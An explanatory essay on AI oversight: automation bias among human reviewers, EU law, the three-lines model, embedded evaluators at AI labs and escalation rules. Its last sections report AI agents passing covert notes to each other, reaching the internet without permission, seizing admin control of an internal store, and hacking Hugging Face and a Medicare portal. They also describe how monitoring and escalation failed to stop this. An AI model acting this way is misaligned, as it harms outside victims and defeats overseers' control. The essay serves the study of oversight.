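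The bank's overseers are better off than the tutors in one respect, because overturning a refusal helps that applicant at once. But an overseer who overturns the same kind of refusal every few weeks, and never hears that anyone has corrected the payslip reader, has good reason to think her work is for show. She may still take the blame when the fault becomes public. The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a briefing for organisations that automate decisions, calls this the "moral crumple zone", a term from the researcher Madeleine Elish. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology, as a car's crumple zone absorbs an impact and protects the driver.

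### Does a human in the loop make the system safe?

A lot rests on the belief that it does. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 AI agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. The European Union briefing names twelve assumptions about human oversight that it considers flawed, among them that automation leaves human judgement alone and that a person plus a machine works better than either. Written out as an argument, the belief needs at least these premises:

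1. A wrong decision looks wrong in the material the reviewer sees.
2. The reviewer examines the case closely enough to notice.
3. She forms her own judgement instead of adopting the system's.
4. She can overturn the decision and is willing to.
5. She corrects more errors than she introduces.

So: a human in the loop makes the system safe.

At the bank, a misread payslip doesn't look wrong unless the screen shows the income figure. A defender of the argument can reply that the bank should show it, so this is probably the easiest objection to answer. The bank would find it harder to promise that overseers will examine decisions closely. When they read only their random sample, nobody looks at 98% of the decisions, and when they work from the monitor's flags, they have two minutes for each.

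Overseers could also lose their independent judgement less obviously. Several tutors valued the task for what it taught them, but Faas and colleagues caution that designing oversight work to be instructive may make overseers' judgements depend on the system they are meant to assess. A loan officer who learned the trade by reading the system's decisions could have this problem. An overseer may also have the formal power to overturn decisions but avoid using it if she has to write a report for each override.

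Reviewers can miss real faults, and they can also overturn sound decisions. Suppose the bank's tired team recognises 60% of the real faults and wrongly overturns 10% of the 495 sound decisions that the monitor flagged. It corrects 48 errors a day and creates about 50. If all errors are equally bad, the bank would do slightly better without the reviewers. A fresh team that recognises 90% of the faults and wrongly overturns 5% of the sound decisions corrects 72 errors a day and creates about 25, a net reduction of about 47.

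In the programming experiment, people fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors that the automatic checks had let through. This still supports the claim that human review makes a system safer, as long as reviewers fix more errors than they introduce. The claim also depends on everyone else behaving as they would without reviewers. The European Union briefing warns that organisations and the people affected may assume that operators will catch every anomaly. If the provider tests less because the bank has overseers, applicants could end up less protected than they would be without any.

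### What might keep oversight working

The bank should probably begin with the planted test cases mentioned earlier, which are files with known errors. Without them it can't tell whether its team recognises 90% of faults or 60%. Twenty such files per reviewer would help a lot. A reviewer who recognises 90% of faults will spot 18 on average, while one who recognises 60% will average 12 and has less than a 1% chance of spotting 18 or more.

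It is less clear whether planted cases also keep people alert. The jump from 28% to 51% in the programming experiment came after participants saw their own misses. One said this made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. But every participant got this feedback, so there was no comparison group, and some of the gain may have come from practice. In the second round, participants ran better-aimed tests and read the results more accurately, but didn't check more often. This suggests that showing a reviewer exactly what she missed matters more than keeping her nervous. If the effect fades as fast as the 1-in-11 result suggests, the bank would have to plant cases every day and keep the planted files apart from real loans.

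Reviewers could also get better evidence. Wang and colleagues recommend telling reviewers the proposed action, what has already been checked, how uncertain the result is, and what they have to decide. For a refused loan, a reviewer might see the extracted income beside the applicant's average monthly deposits, with a note that the monitor has not compared them. This targets the cause of most of the programmers' misses, which was that they didn't know what the passing checks had left out. Dissanayake and colleagues propose similar help but haven't tested it.

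A second AI system could do some of the reviewing without getting bored, but it can also fail to act on evidence of an error. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of systems made of several AI agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An AI model annotated the runs, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. A second system helps most when it checks evidence the first didn't use, such as the bank statement when the first relied on the payslip.

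Reviewers can catch more faults when they get fewer alerts. Suppose the bank makes the monitor less sensitive, so that it flags 70% of wrong decisions instead of 80%, and 2% of right ones instead of 5%. The reviewers now get 268 flags a day, of which 70 are real. If the lighter load brings their recognition rate back up to 90%, they catch 63 faults a day, compared with 48 for the tired team with the more sensitive monitor. They catch more than that team as long as they recognise at least 69% of the real faults flagged, which the bank can check with planted cases.

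The choice of system also affects how much work people must review, and a bank that compares products only by accuracy would miss this. In one comparison that Wang and colleagues report, two AI systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy, but people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability target. At 10,000 decisions a day, a gap that size would add 960 files to the daily review.

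Rotation has the least evidence behind it. Mackworth's result suggests that people who swap tasks before their attention fades would miss less, and assessing some loans by hand would address Bainbridge's worry about lost practice. But neither the tutors nor the programmers rotated, so this reasoning relies on older work on other tasks. Rotation also has a drawback at the bank, where only someone who remembers the last two cases can spot the payslip fault, so the team would need its shared log even more.

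The tutors' experience offers some evidence that variety and visible results help. After two months, Faas and colleagues gave them new software that let them choose which conversations to review, share odd ones with each other and receive comments on their feedback. The researchers also used what the tutors had said to rewrite the assistant's instructions. Seven of the eight tutors liked being able to choose. All but one rated themselves as more competent than before, and the other's rating stayed the same. But they still doubted whether their feedback mattered, and all but one rated the task as no more sociable than before, or less so, despite praising the sharing feature in discussion. Better software made the job more bearable, but it couldn't replace a regular report to the overseers on what had changed because of them, which the bank could send for almost nothing.

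### Whether law can correct automation bias

The AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe it is the first EU law to explicitly name a cognitive bias, and they found little in the legislative history to explain why it names only this one. They doubt that the rule will work as written.

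Part of Laux and Ruschemeier's objection is that the Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's obligations. Tiredness, workload, training, accountability and screen design all affect how readily people defer to a machine. The software company controls the screen and the instructions, while the bank controls nearly everything else. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read the deployer's duty to supply competent, trained and supported overseers as covering the bias too, but a court would have to agree.

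Laux and Ruschemeier also worry that providers will treat the rule as a duty to print a warning. The programming experiment gives some support to this worry. Its participants knew that the checks were incomplete, but they still missed 72% of the hidden errors in the first round. The experiment had no unwarned group for comparison, so the warning may have helped a little, but it was plainly not enough. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning that changes nothing shouldn't count as compliance, because the Act demands effective oversight.

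Enforcing that reading would be difficult. A single wrongly confirmed refusal doesn't show that the reviewer deferred to the machine, because she might have made the same mistake alone. To establish a bias, a regulator needs many decisions and some idea of the right answer for each. There is a right answer when a payslip is misread, but there may not be one when the question is fairness. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring tool whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's. If the tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio is 75% and the tool fails that test, but a court applying discrimination law might find no discrimination. Laux and Ruschemeier expect cases to depend on expert witnesses who examine the working conditions and records, such as time stamps that show how long a reviewer spent on each file.

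A law aimed at one bias could also push people into the opposite one. Psychologists have documented algorithm aversion, in which people trust an algorithm less than a human even when the algorithm is more accurate. A provider trying to comply might fill the screen with doubts about the system's reliability, and reviewers would then overturn sound decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier allow that lawmakers might accept these errors to keep people in charge. The errors would harm both the bank and applicants who lost loans that the system had rightly approved.

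Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the European technical standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. The standards would cover every relevant bias and bind providers and, ideally, deployers. Standards are easier to revise than the Act, so the duty could change as the evidence does. But the research is unsettled, and a company could find a study to support most arrangements. Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge this uncertainty and the risk that industry captures the drafting.

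EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can itself count as such a decision if the lender's final answer depends decisively on it, even if an employee had the formal power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a bank could satisfy the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under data protection law. A court applying this test needs to know how much the score determined the outcome, but not whether the loan officer was aware of her bias. The score's influence is also hard to prove from outside, but a bank whose officers have followed the score in every referred case for a year would struggle to argue that they were making the decisions.

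The most direct approach would be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier call this a possible gold standard but expect lawmakers to be reluctant to impose the cost on every high-risk system, though the draft European standard on human oversight does have a heading on such tests. For work like the bank's, where many errors can be checked against a clear right answer, testing need not take long. A reviewer would spend 40 minutes on twenty planted files at two minutes each.

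## How companies divide the work of oversight

At the bank, only the head of lending can switch the system off, and he also has to keep up the number of loans. The bank needs someone without a lending target who can challenge him, and someone else to check that this happens, rather than just more overseers. Banks' standard way to arrange this is the three-lines model, which became much more popular after the 2007–2008 financial crisis exposed how badly many of them had managed risk.

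### The three lines

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes who would do what if an AI company adopted this model. The first line is the people who build and run the system, who have to manage its risks because they are closest to them. This responsibility runs from the manager of a single product up to the executive in charge of products or research. Schuett advises against splitting the top responsibility between executives, because this can dilute it.

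Risk, legal and compliance staff form the second line. They offer expertise that engineers lack, such as how to comply with a new law, and they monitor and challenge how engineers handle risk. The third line is internal audit, a permanent team independent of management that assesses everyone else's work and reports to the board. Non-executive directors need this team because they work part-time and depend heavily on information from the executives they are supposed to supervise.

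The bank could divide its tasks like this:

| Task | Who does it | Line |
|---|---|---|
| Re-reading 200 decisions a day | Overseers, under the head of lending | First |
| Monthly performance checks | Risk team, under the chief risk officer | Second |
| Incident log | Overseers write it, the risk team looks for patterns | First and second |
| Suspending the system | Head of lending or chief risk officer, each acting alone | First and second |
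| Yearly audit of all of the above | Internal audit, reporting to the board's audit committee | Third |

Loans take a year to go bad, so in its monthly checks the risk team has to study the system's current decisions. Whether it spots a fault depends largely on how it breaks down the figures. The payslip fault adds 300 refusals a month across 300,000 applications, which raises the refusal rate by 0.1 percentage points, too little for anyone to notice. But if 2% of applicants are on weekly wages, those 300 refusals are concentrated among 6,000 people and raise their refusal rate by five points. The risk team would probably think of separating out weekly-paid applicants only if an overseer had mentioned them in the log.

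It is harder to decide who should have the power to suspend the system. Schuett reports the criticism that people in the first line have historically had incentives to put profit ahead of reducing risk, which is a reason to give the chief risk officer this power too. But he counts legal and compliance staff as first line if they make the decisions themselves, so a risk officer who can suspend the system no longer fits neatly into the second line. The bank should probably accept this overlap. It should also allow partial suspensions, which are much easier to carry out. Sending only the weekly-paid applicants to loan officers would mean 200 files a day, or about 17 hours of work at five minutes each. That would take two extra people, while a full suspension would take more than 100.

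Internal audit shouldn't be able to switch the AI system off, because it would later have to judge its own decision to do so. Its job is to check whether the other oversight arrangements work. An auditor could plant files with known errors, ask the head of lending to practise suspending the system, and read the tickets that the provider's support desk closed without a fix.

Most large companies outside the technology industry say they work this way. Schuett cites a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, in which 88% of respondents, and 96% of those at financial institutions, said their organisation had adopted the model. In 2022 he found no public sign that the big technology companies or the AI research labs had adopted it.

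He also found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. The nearest evidence, a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, covers internal audit alone. In that survey, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. The sample is small, and managers' impressions of risk may be wrong.

Critics also have specific complaints. Risk staff may see only what the first line shows them, and may lack the skill to challenge it. Extra layers cost money and slow things down. They can also make everyone feel safer than they are because, in the words of one work Schuett cites, "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The two overseers in the hiring example faced the same risk. Schuett takes these shortcomings seriously but doesn't think they discredit the whole model, and he expects it to uncover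 some gaps that would otherwise go unnoticed. This seems right for the bank, where the most obvious gap is that nobody outside the lending department looks at refusals.

### What standards and laws require

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary US guide from 2023, puts its advice on organisations under the heading "Govern". A company that follows this advice writes down who is responsible for which risks and how those people communicate, and trains them. It also defines the role of anyone who oversees an AI system and makes senior executives responsible for decisions about AI risk. The company chooses the people and the structure itself.

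ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published the same year, goes further because an outside body can certify a company against it. The company needs an AI policy, assigned roles, risk and impact assessments, internal audits at planned intervals, and regular reviews by top management. With a certificate, the bank could show its customers that it follows this process, but it could still miss the payslip fault if none of its risk assessments considered weekly wages.

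The AI Act sets firmer duties for high-risk systems. Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. Much of that data has to come from deployers, who must monitor the system and pass relevant information back to the provider. A bank that follows the governance rules in financial services law counts as having met the duty to monitor.

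Article 73 covers serious incidents, which the Act defines narrowly. A provider must tell the national authority as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If the provider needs more time to investigate, it can send an incomplete report first. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the authorities.

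The time limits start when the provider finds out. Suppose the payslip fault mostly affected one ethnic group and so breached its members' fundamental rights. If an overseer suspected this in March but told nobody until September, the provider could report it in late September and still be on time. These duties should apply to the bank's system from December 2027, along with the rest of the high-risk rules.

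The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to Schuett's proposal. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. It wouldn't cover the bank, but it might cover the company whose language model reads the payslips. Measure 8.1 has signatories assign responsibility for four things:

- overseeing the risks, for example through a board committee
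- owning the risks, which falls to executives and the managers under them
- supporting and monitoring that work, for example through a chief risk officer
- giving the board assurance that it is adequate, for example through a head of internal audit

The executive responsible for support and monitoring may not also run research or product development. At the bank, an equivalent rule would stop the head of lending from also serving as chief risk officer. Measure 8.2 requires signatories to give the people assigned these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. A safety team needs computing power to run large models in order to test them. Measure 8.3 also requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture.

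### Who can delay a release

When OpenAI set up its board's Safety and Security Committee in 2024, chief executive Sam Altman helped lead it, and its role was to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Later that year, the company made it an independent oversight committee without Altman, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI said that the committee, along with the full board, could now delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns.

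The committee became more important when OpenAI restructured in 2025. Fortune (2025) describes a four-person panel that can halt the release of a system it finds unsafe, and links the panel's new significance to the California and Delaware regulators who had to approve the restructuring. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group, explains that the committee acts for the nonprofit, which oversees OpenAI's business and appoints and can remove its directors. Kolter therefore answers to the nonprofit rather than to the executives who launch products. During Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Kolter testified that the committee had delayed releases. This is more persuasive than an unused written power, though Not For Private Gain still calls the evidence limited.

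The committee depends on company leadership to brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases. Before the GPT-4o update, some expert testers felt that something was off. If leadership leaves a concern like that out of the briefing, the directors may never hear of it. To address this problem, Schuett proposes an internal audit team that reports directly to the board.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before the release of any model with "High" capability, meaning it could amplify existing routes to severe harm. A model with "Critical" capability, which could open up new routes to severe harm, also needs safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, which leadership can accept or reject.

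Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, since replaced, a designated Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model was safe enough to release. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors.

Google DeepMind uses internal councils for oversight. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework required a response plan when a model reached a dangerous level of capability. The plan was to be reviewed by councils such as the AGI Safety Council, led at the time by company co-founder Shane Legg, and the Responsibility and Safety Council.

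In the Anthropic and Google DeepMind arrangements, the people with the power to block a launch worked for the company that wanted to launch. They may well have used that power, but a board that hears only their conclusion can't easily tell whether they reached it carefully.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

An embedded evaluator belongs to an outside organisation but works inside an AI company to assess its systems and safeguards. Interest in embedded evaluators grew after July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents worked together to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September Anthropic pledged to bring in evaluators with the kind of access employees have, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

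Outside testers often received only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A model can do serious damage inside the company long before its release. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Apollo Research is a safety organisation that sells monitoring software and has since become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The first two reasons are still hard to dispute. For example, an inspector who saw only the bank's scoring model would not learn how the bank handles an overseer's complaint.

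Anthropic's agreement gives outsiders the most access. Its *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the models' internal design). Anthropic has told its staff to share other information with METR. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic excludes architecture because of a high risk of leaks.

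Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR at the top. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the bottom tier, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI began with a small pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026, to which METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* says that the researchers could study internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but that OpenAI accompanied them on site and their devices never left the building. They spent the three weeks stress-testing the software that monitors OpenAI's agents, and METR reports that they found several new vulnerabilities.

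In November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, each with its own task. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months checking whether models try to subvert OpenAI's controls, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The research lab Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

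In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes these projects but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is a serious omission because such checks are the core of an internal auditor's job.

Apollo Research's evaluators can have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, the evaluators must involve OpenAI first, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told the station that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more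 people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The approval rule could do more harm than the lack of access to Slack. Evaluators can request missing documents they know about, but they depend on employees to tell them about concerns that nobody has written down. An employee is less likely to do so if the company will hear about the conversation beforehand. OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety researchers, citing their handling of sensitive information. The researchers dispute that reason.

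### What evaluators may publish

Anthropic can't veto what METR concludes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what was removed. Readers then at least know that something is missing and whether METR thinks it matters.

These redactions can still remove a lot. METR later reported on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, and stated that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, notes that the analysis of possible bottlenecks was among the missing parts. Outside readers can therefore see METR's conclusion that research has accelerated, but can't check some of the main reasons for it.

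OpenAI's earlier terms were stricter. Its communications and legal team had to review and approve the evaluation of the model GPT-5.6 Sol that METR (2026) published in June 2026. After the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose the redactions independently.

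Apollo Research negotiated better terms in November. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learned from talking to an employee only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Transluce, by contrast, may not publish its results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

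### Independence against knowledge

Critics of all these arrangements object that a company shouldn't choose who evaluates it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for often approving the individual members of the evaluation teams and setting different terms for each organisation. Even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to be lenient if she wants to be invited back. METR's *Featured Research* says that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but METR relies on companies for access and free use of their models.

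Some evidence suggests that an evaluator chosen by the company can still be blunt. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report and wrote that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. It faulted the staff survey behind the argument for its small sample and framing, among other things. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. This counts in favour of both organisations, but it is one case, and the public would probably never learn about a criticism that an evaluator chose to leave out.

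Companies can reply that a fully independent outsider wouldn't know enough to judge them. Schuett makes a version of this argument for preferring internal audit, saying that outsiders may lack context, companies may withhold sensitive information from them, and an external audit usually covers only one point in time. In the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for example, the three researchers had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

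Outside evaluators know too little mainly because companies limit their time and what they can see, and companies can change both. Their independence depends on other things, such as who appoints them, who can dismiss them and who edits their report. An arrangement can therefore make evaluators well informed, independent, both or neither.

Bank supervision shows that inspectors can work inside a company without being chosen by it. Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The access is comparable, but regulators decide who inspects a bank, while Anthropic picked METR itself. The comparison also makes the arrangement sound larger than it is. A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers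 employee-level access to assess AI risks* argues that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, while six people at an AI company will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

Legislators could require companies to admit outsiders. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, several AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but a pledge lets them set most of the terms. SB 315 in Illinois provides for mandatory external audits. Such audits would be more independent if someone other than the company chose the auditor, and auditors would learn more if they had access like METR's.

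Companies can make some improvements without a new law. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and disclose the limits on access and any redactions. Private interviews would require very little of a company and would reach people whose worries aren't written down in any document.

The bank could do the same with its internal audit. The board's audit committee, rather than the head of lending, should appoint the auditor and decide her pay. The auditor should choose which files to open and which overseers to interview. If the head of lending draws up the interview list, the auditor will probably meet the overseers who have no complaints.

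## How a warning reaches someone who can stop the system

An overseer at the bank who has found three misread payslips needs to escalate the problem, which means passing a warning to someone with the authority to act on it. Escalation is separate from detection, because a tool can raise an alarm and someone can understand it while the system keeps running unchanged.

### What an escalation rule contains

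A usable rule has a threshold, a named recipient, a time limit, and a default action if nobody answers. At the bank, the overseers might have to contact the chief risk officer, or the deputy on duty, whenever their log shows three overturned refusals with the same cause in a month. If the officer hasn't decided what to do within two days, applications of that kind go to loan officers until she does.

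With a threshold of three, the overseer only has to count. She doesn't have to be certain that the system is faulty or wonder whether her worry deserves a senior person's time. Naming the recipient stops colleagues from each assuming that someone else has passed the warning on.

Without a default action, a warning that sits unopened during the officer's two-week holiday means another 140 wrongful refusals, compared with about 20 under the two-day limit. The default action does cost money when the warning is wrong. Sending weekly-paid applicants to loan officers takes about 17 hours of work a day. If one warning in four is right, this spares an average of 2.5 people a day a wrongful refusal, at about seven hours of work per person. A bank that finds this too expensive can raise the threshold.

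Security advisers recommend much the same for AI agents. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) advises companies to set clear thresholds for events such as unauthorised access, decide beforehand how they will isolate the agent, and investigate before restoring its access. A company therefore needs a rule for restarting an agent as well as for stopping it.

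### Two early warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking skills, for which the company had left off some of its usual safeguards. The agents were supposed to work separately, but since May some had been leaving each other notes in an internal software store. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, released on 26 August, shows that staff came across this activity at least twice before the attack.

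Around 26 May, "an internal team" saw an agent using the message board and found cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI doesn't say which team this was or whom it told, if anyone.

On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test and found that agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice and doesn't say whether anyone more senior considered it.

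In June the alarm worked and people looked into it, so a better alarm would not have changed the outcome. In May the warning apparently never reached the people in charge of security, so the problem seems to have come earlier in the process.

Late on 4 July the agents' activity knocked the software store offline. The next day responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the store down, closed the weakness they knew about and later rebuilt the store, and the tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board at that time. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, confirmed in a post quoted by WIRED that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". The internal team had seen the message board 40 days before the 5 July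 response, and the June responders had seen it eight days before.

That only partly excuses the restart. Jake Williams, an expert quoted by IANS, argues that the security team knew agents were exploiting the software store and still didn't add enough monitoring. He calls this "nothing short of negligence". Williams has the benefit of hindsight, and the responders made the repairs one would expect after an ordinary break-in. But after an ordinary break-in the intruder is locked out, and OpenAI was about to run the same kind of test again.

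### From the attack to the disclosure

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

OpenAI's security team recognised the attack only after another alert, on 19 July, about unusual activity in its own systems. At first nothing linked this activity to Hugging Face. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved, contacted Hugging Face, and learned that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its role publicly on 21 July.

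Once the right people were looking, they made the connection in about a day and took another day to tell the public. Stopping everything took longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, but it found and shut down one more version on 29 July. To stop a model quickly, a company needs to know beforehand where every copy is running.

### A pause unless someone can rule out danger

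In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, OpenAI admits that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. Its chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, did not cover the July tests. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during evaluations or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). For its more powerful Astra-class models, it also requires monitoring during all other tool use.

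OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after the monitoring detects something worrying. The most severe alerts page them at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is a false positive.

Under the new rule, the on-call staff would need a reason to let the test continue, rather than a reason to stop it as they did on 27 June. If both half-hour limits are met, the test pauses about an hour after monitoring detects the problem. Jeff Brown, another expert quoted by IANS, notes that the agents went from compromising one Hugging Face machine to controlling several clusters in under 13 hours. A pause an hour after detection would have left them much less time to do this.

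CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that unresolved issues will pause the work automatically, but according to OpenAI's own description, people have to pause it. The company is still building a way to end a test when nobody answers the page, and describes fully autonomous shutdown as an end goal. Until then, the default action meant for when staff don't respond still depends on those same staff.

OpenAI is also still developing a framework that defines which behaviour staff must escalate and how urgently, along with clearer rules on who may stop a run or approve a restart. How well these work will depend largely on what counts as a false positive. The tool's alert on 27 June was correct, because agents were scanning the network. A future responder could decide that such behaviour is normal in a hacking test and dismiss the alert as false, especially if worn down by too many alerts. OpenAI could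 prevent this by reserving "false positive" for alerts about things that didn't happen, and requiring a second person to agree before anyone dismisses a real event as harmless.

### What outsiders could check

Outsiders have little independent evidence about how OpenAI handled the warnings. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) explains that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes both early warnings, the response on 5 July, and the alert on 19 July. METR and Redwood received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and spoke to some staff. The security company CrowdStrike validated OpenAI's key findings, but OpenAI had also hired CrowdStrike as an adviser.

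News coverage doesn't explain why staff who knew about the message board hadn't told the security leaders. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* takes its account of May and June from OpenAI's report. That account is still fairly believable, since it embarrasses the company that wrote it, but it doesn't give the reason. When WIRED asked for one, a spokesperson repeated that, with hindsight, OpenAI could have responded earlier. The company's documents differ slightly on this point. In the technical report the early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, and in the summary they "should" have.

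OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but it is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch the next incident, because the company used lessons from this one to make its monitors better at spotting such behaviour. A page also only gets a warning to the on-call staff, and the warning on 27 June had already reached them.

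More information may come out through the courts or regulators. WIRED reports that the attorneys general of 15 states asked OpenAI to preserve evidence, and that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company. The embedded evaluators who arrived later have other tasks.

### The Medicare portal

Escalation can also fail between organisations. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved non-public data, although OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

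OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. At 2.42 am Australian time on 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency after agent*, the minister responsible admitted that staff checked this inbox only once a day and that it was prone to hoaxes. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email.

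The response times in the two cases look very different:

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal (Australian dates) |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in begins | 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI knows of its role | 20 July, after 9 days | By 12 August, after up to 54 days |
| OpenAI tells the victim | The same day | 10 September, at least 29 days later |
| The public learns of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 24 September |

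OpenAI took less than a day to contact Hugging Face, which had already announced an attack, but at least four weeks to contact the victim in the Medicare case, which didn't know it had been breached. This could be because Hugging Face was the more urgent case. The Medicare access was already about two months old when OpenAI documented it, and Australia's deputy prime minister called its impact "relatively minor", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports. But victims that are unaware of a break-in depend most on being told. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email.

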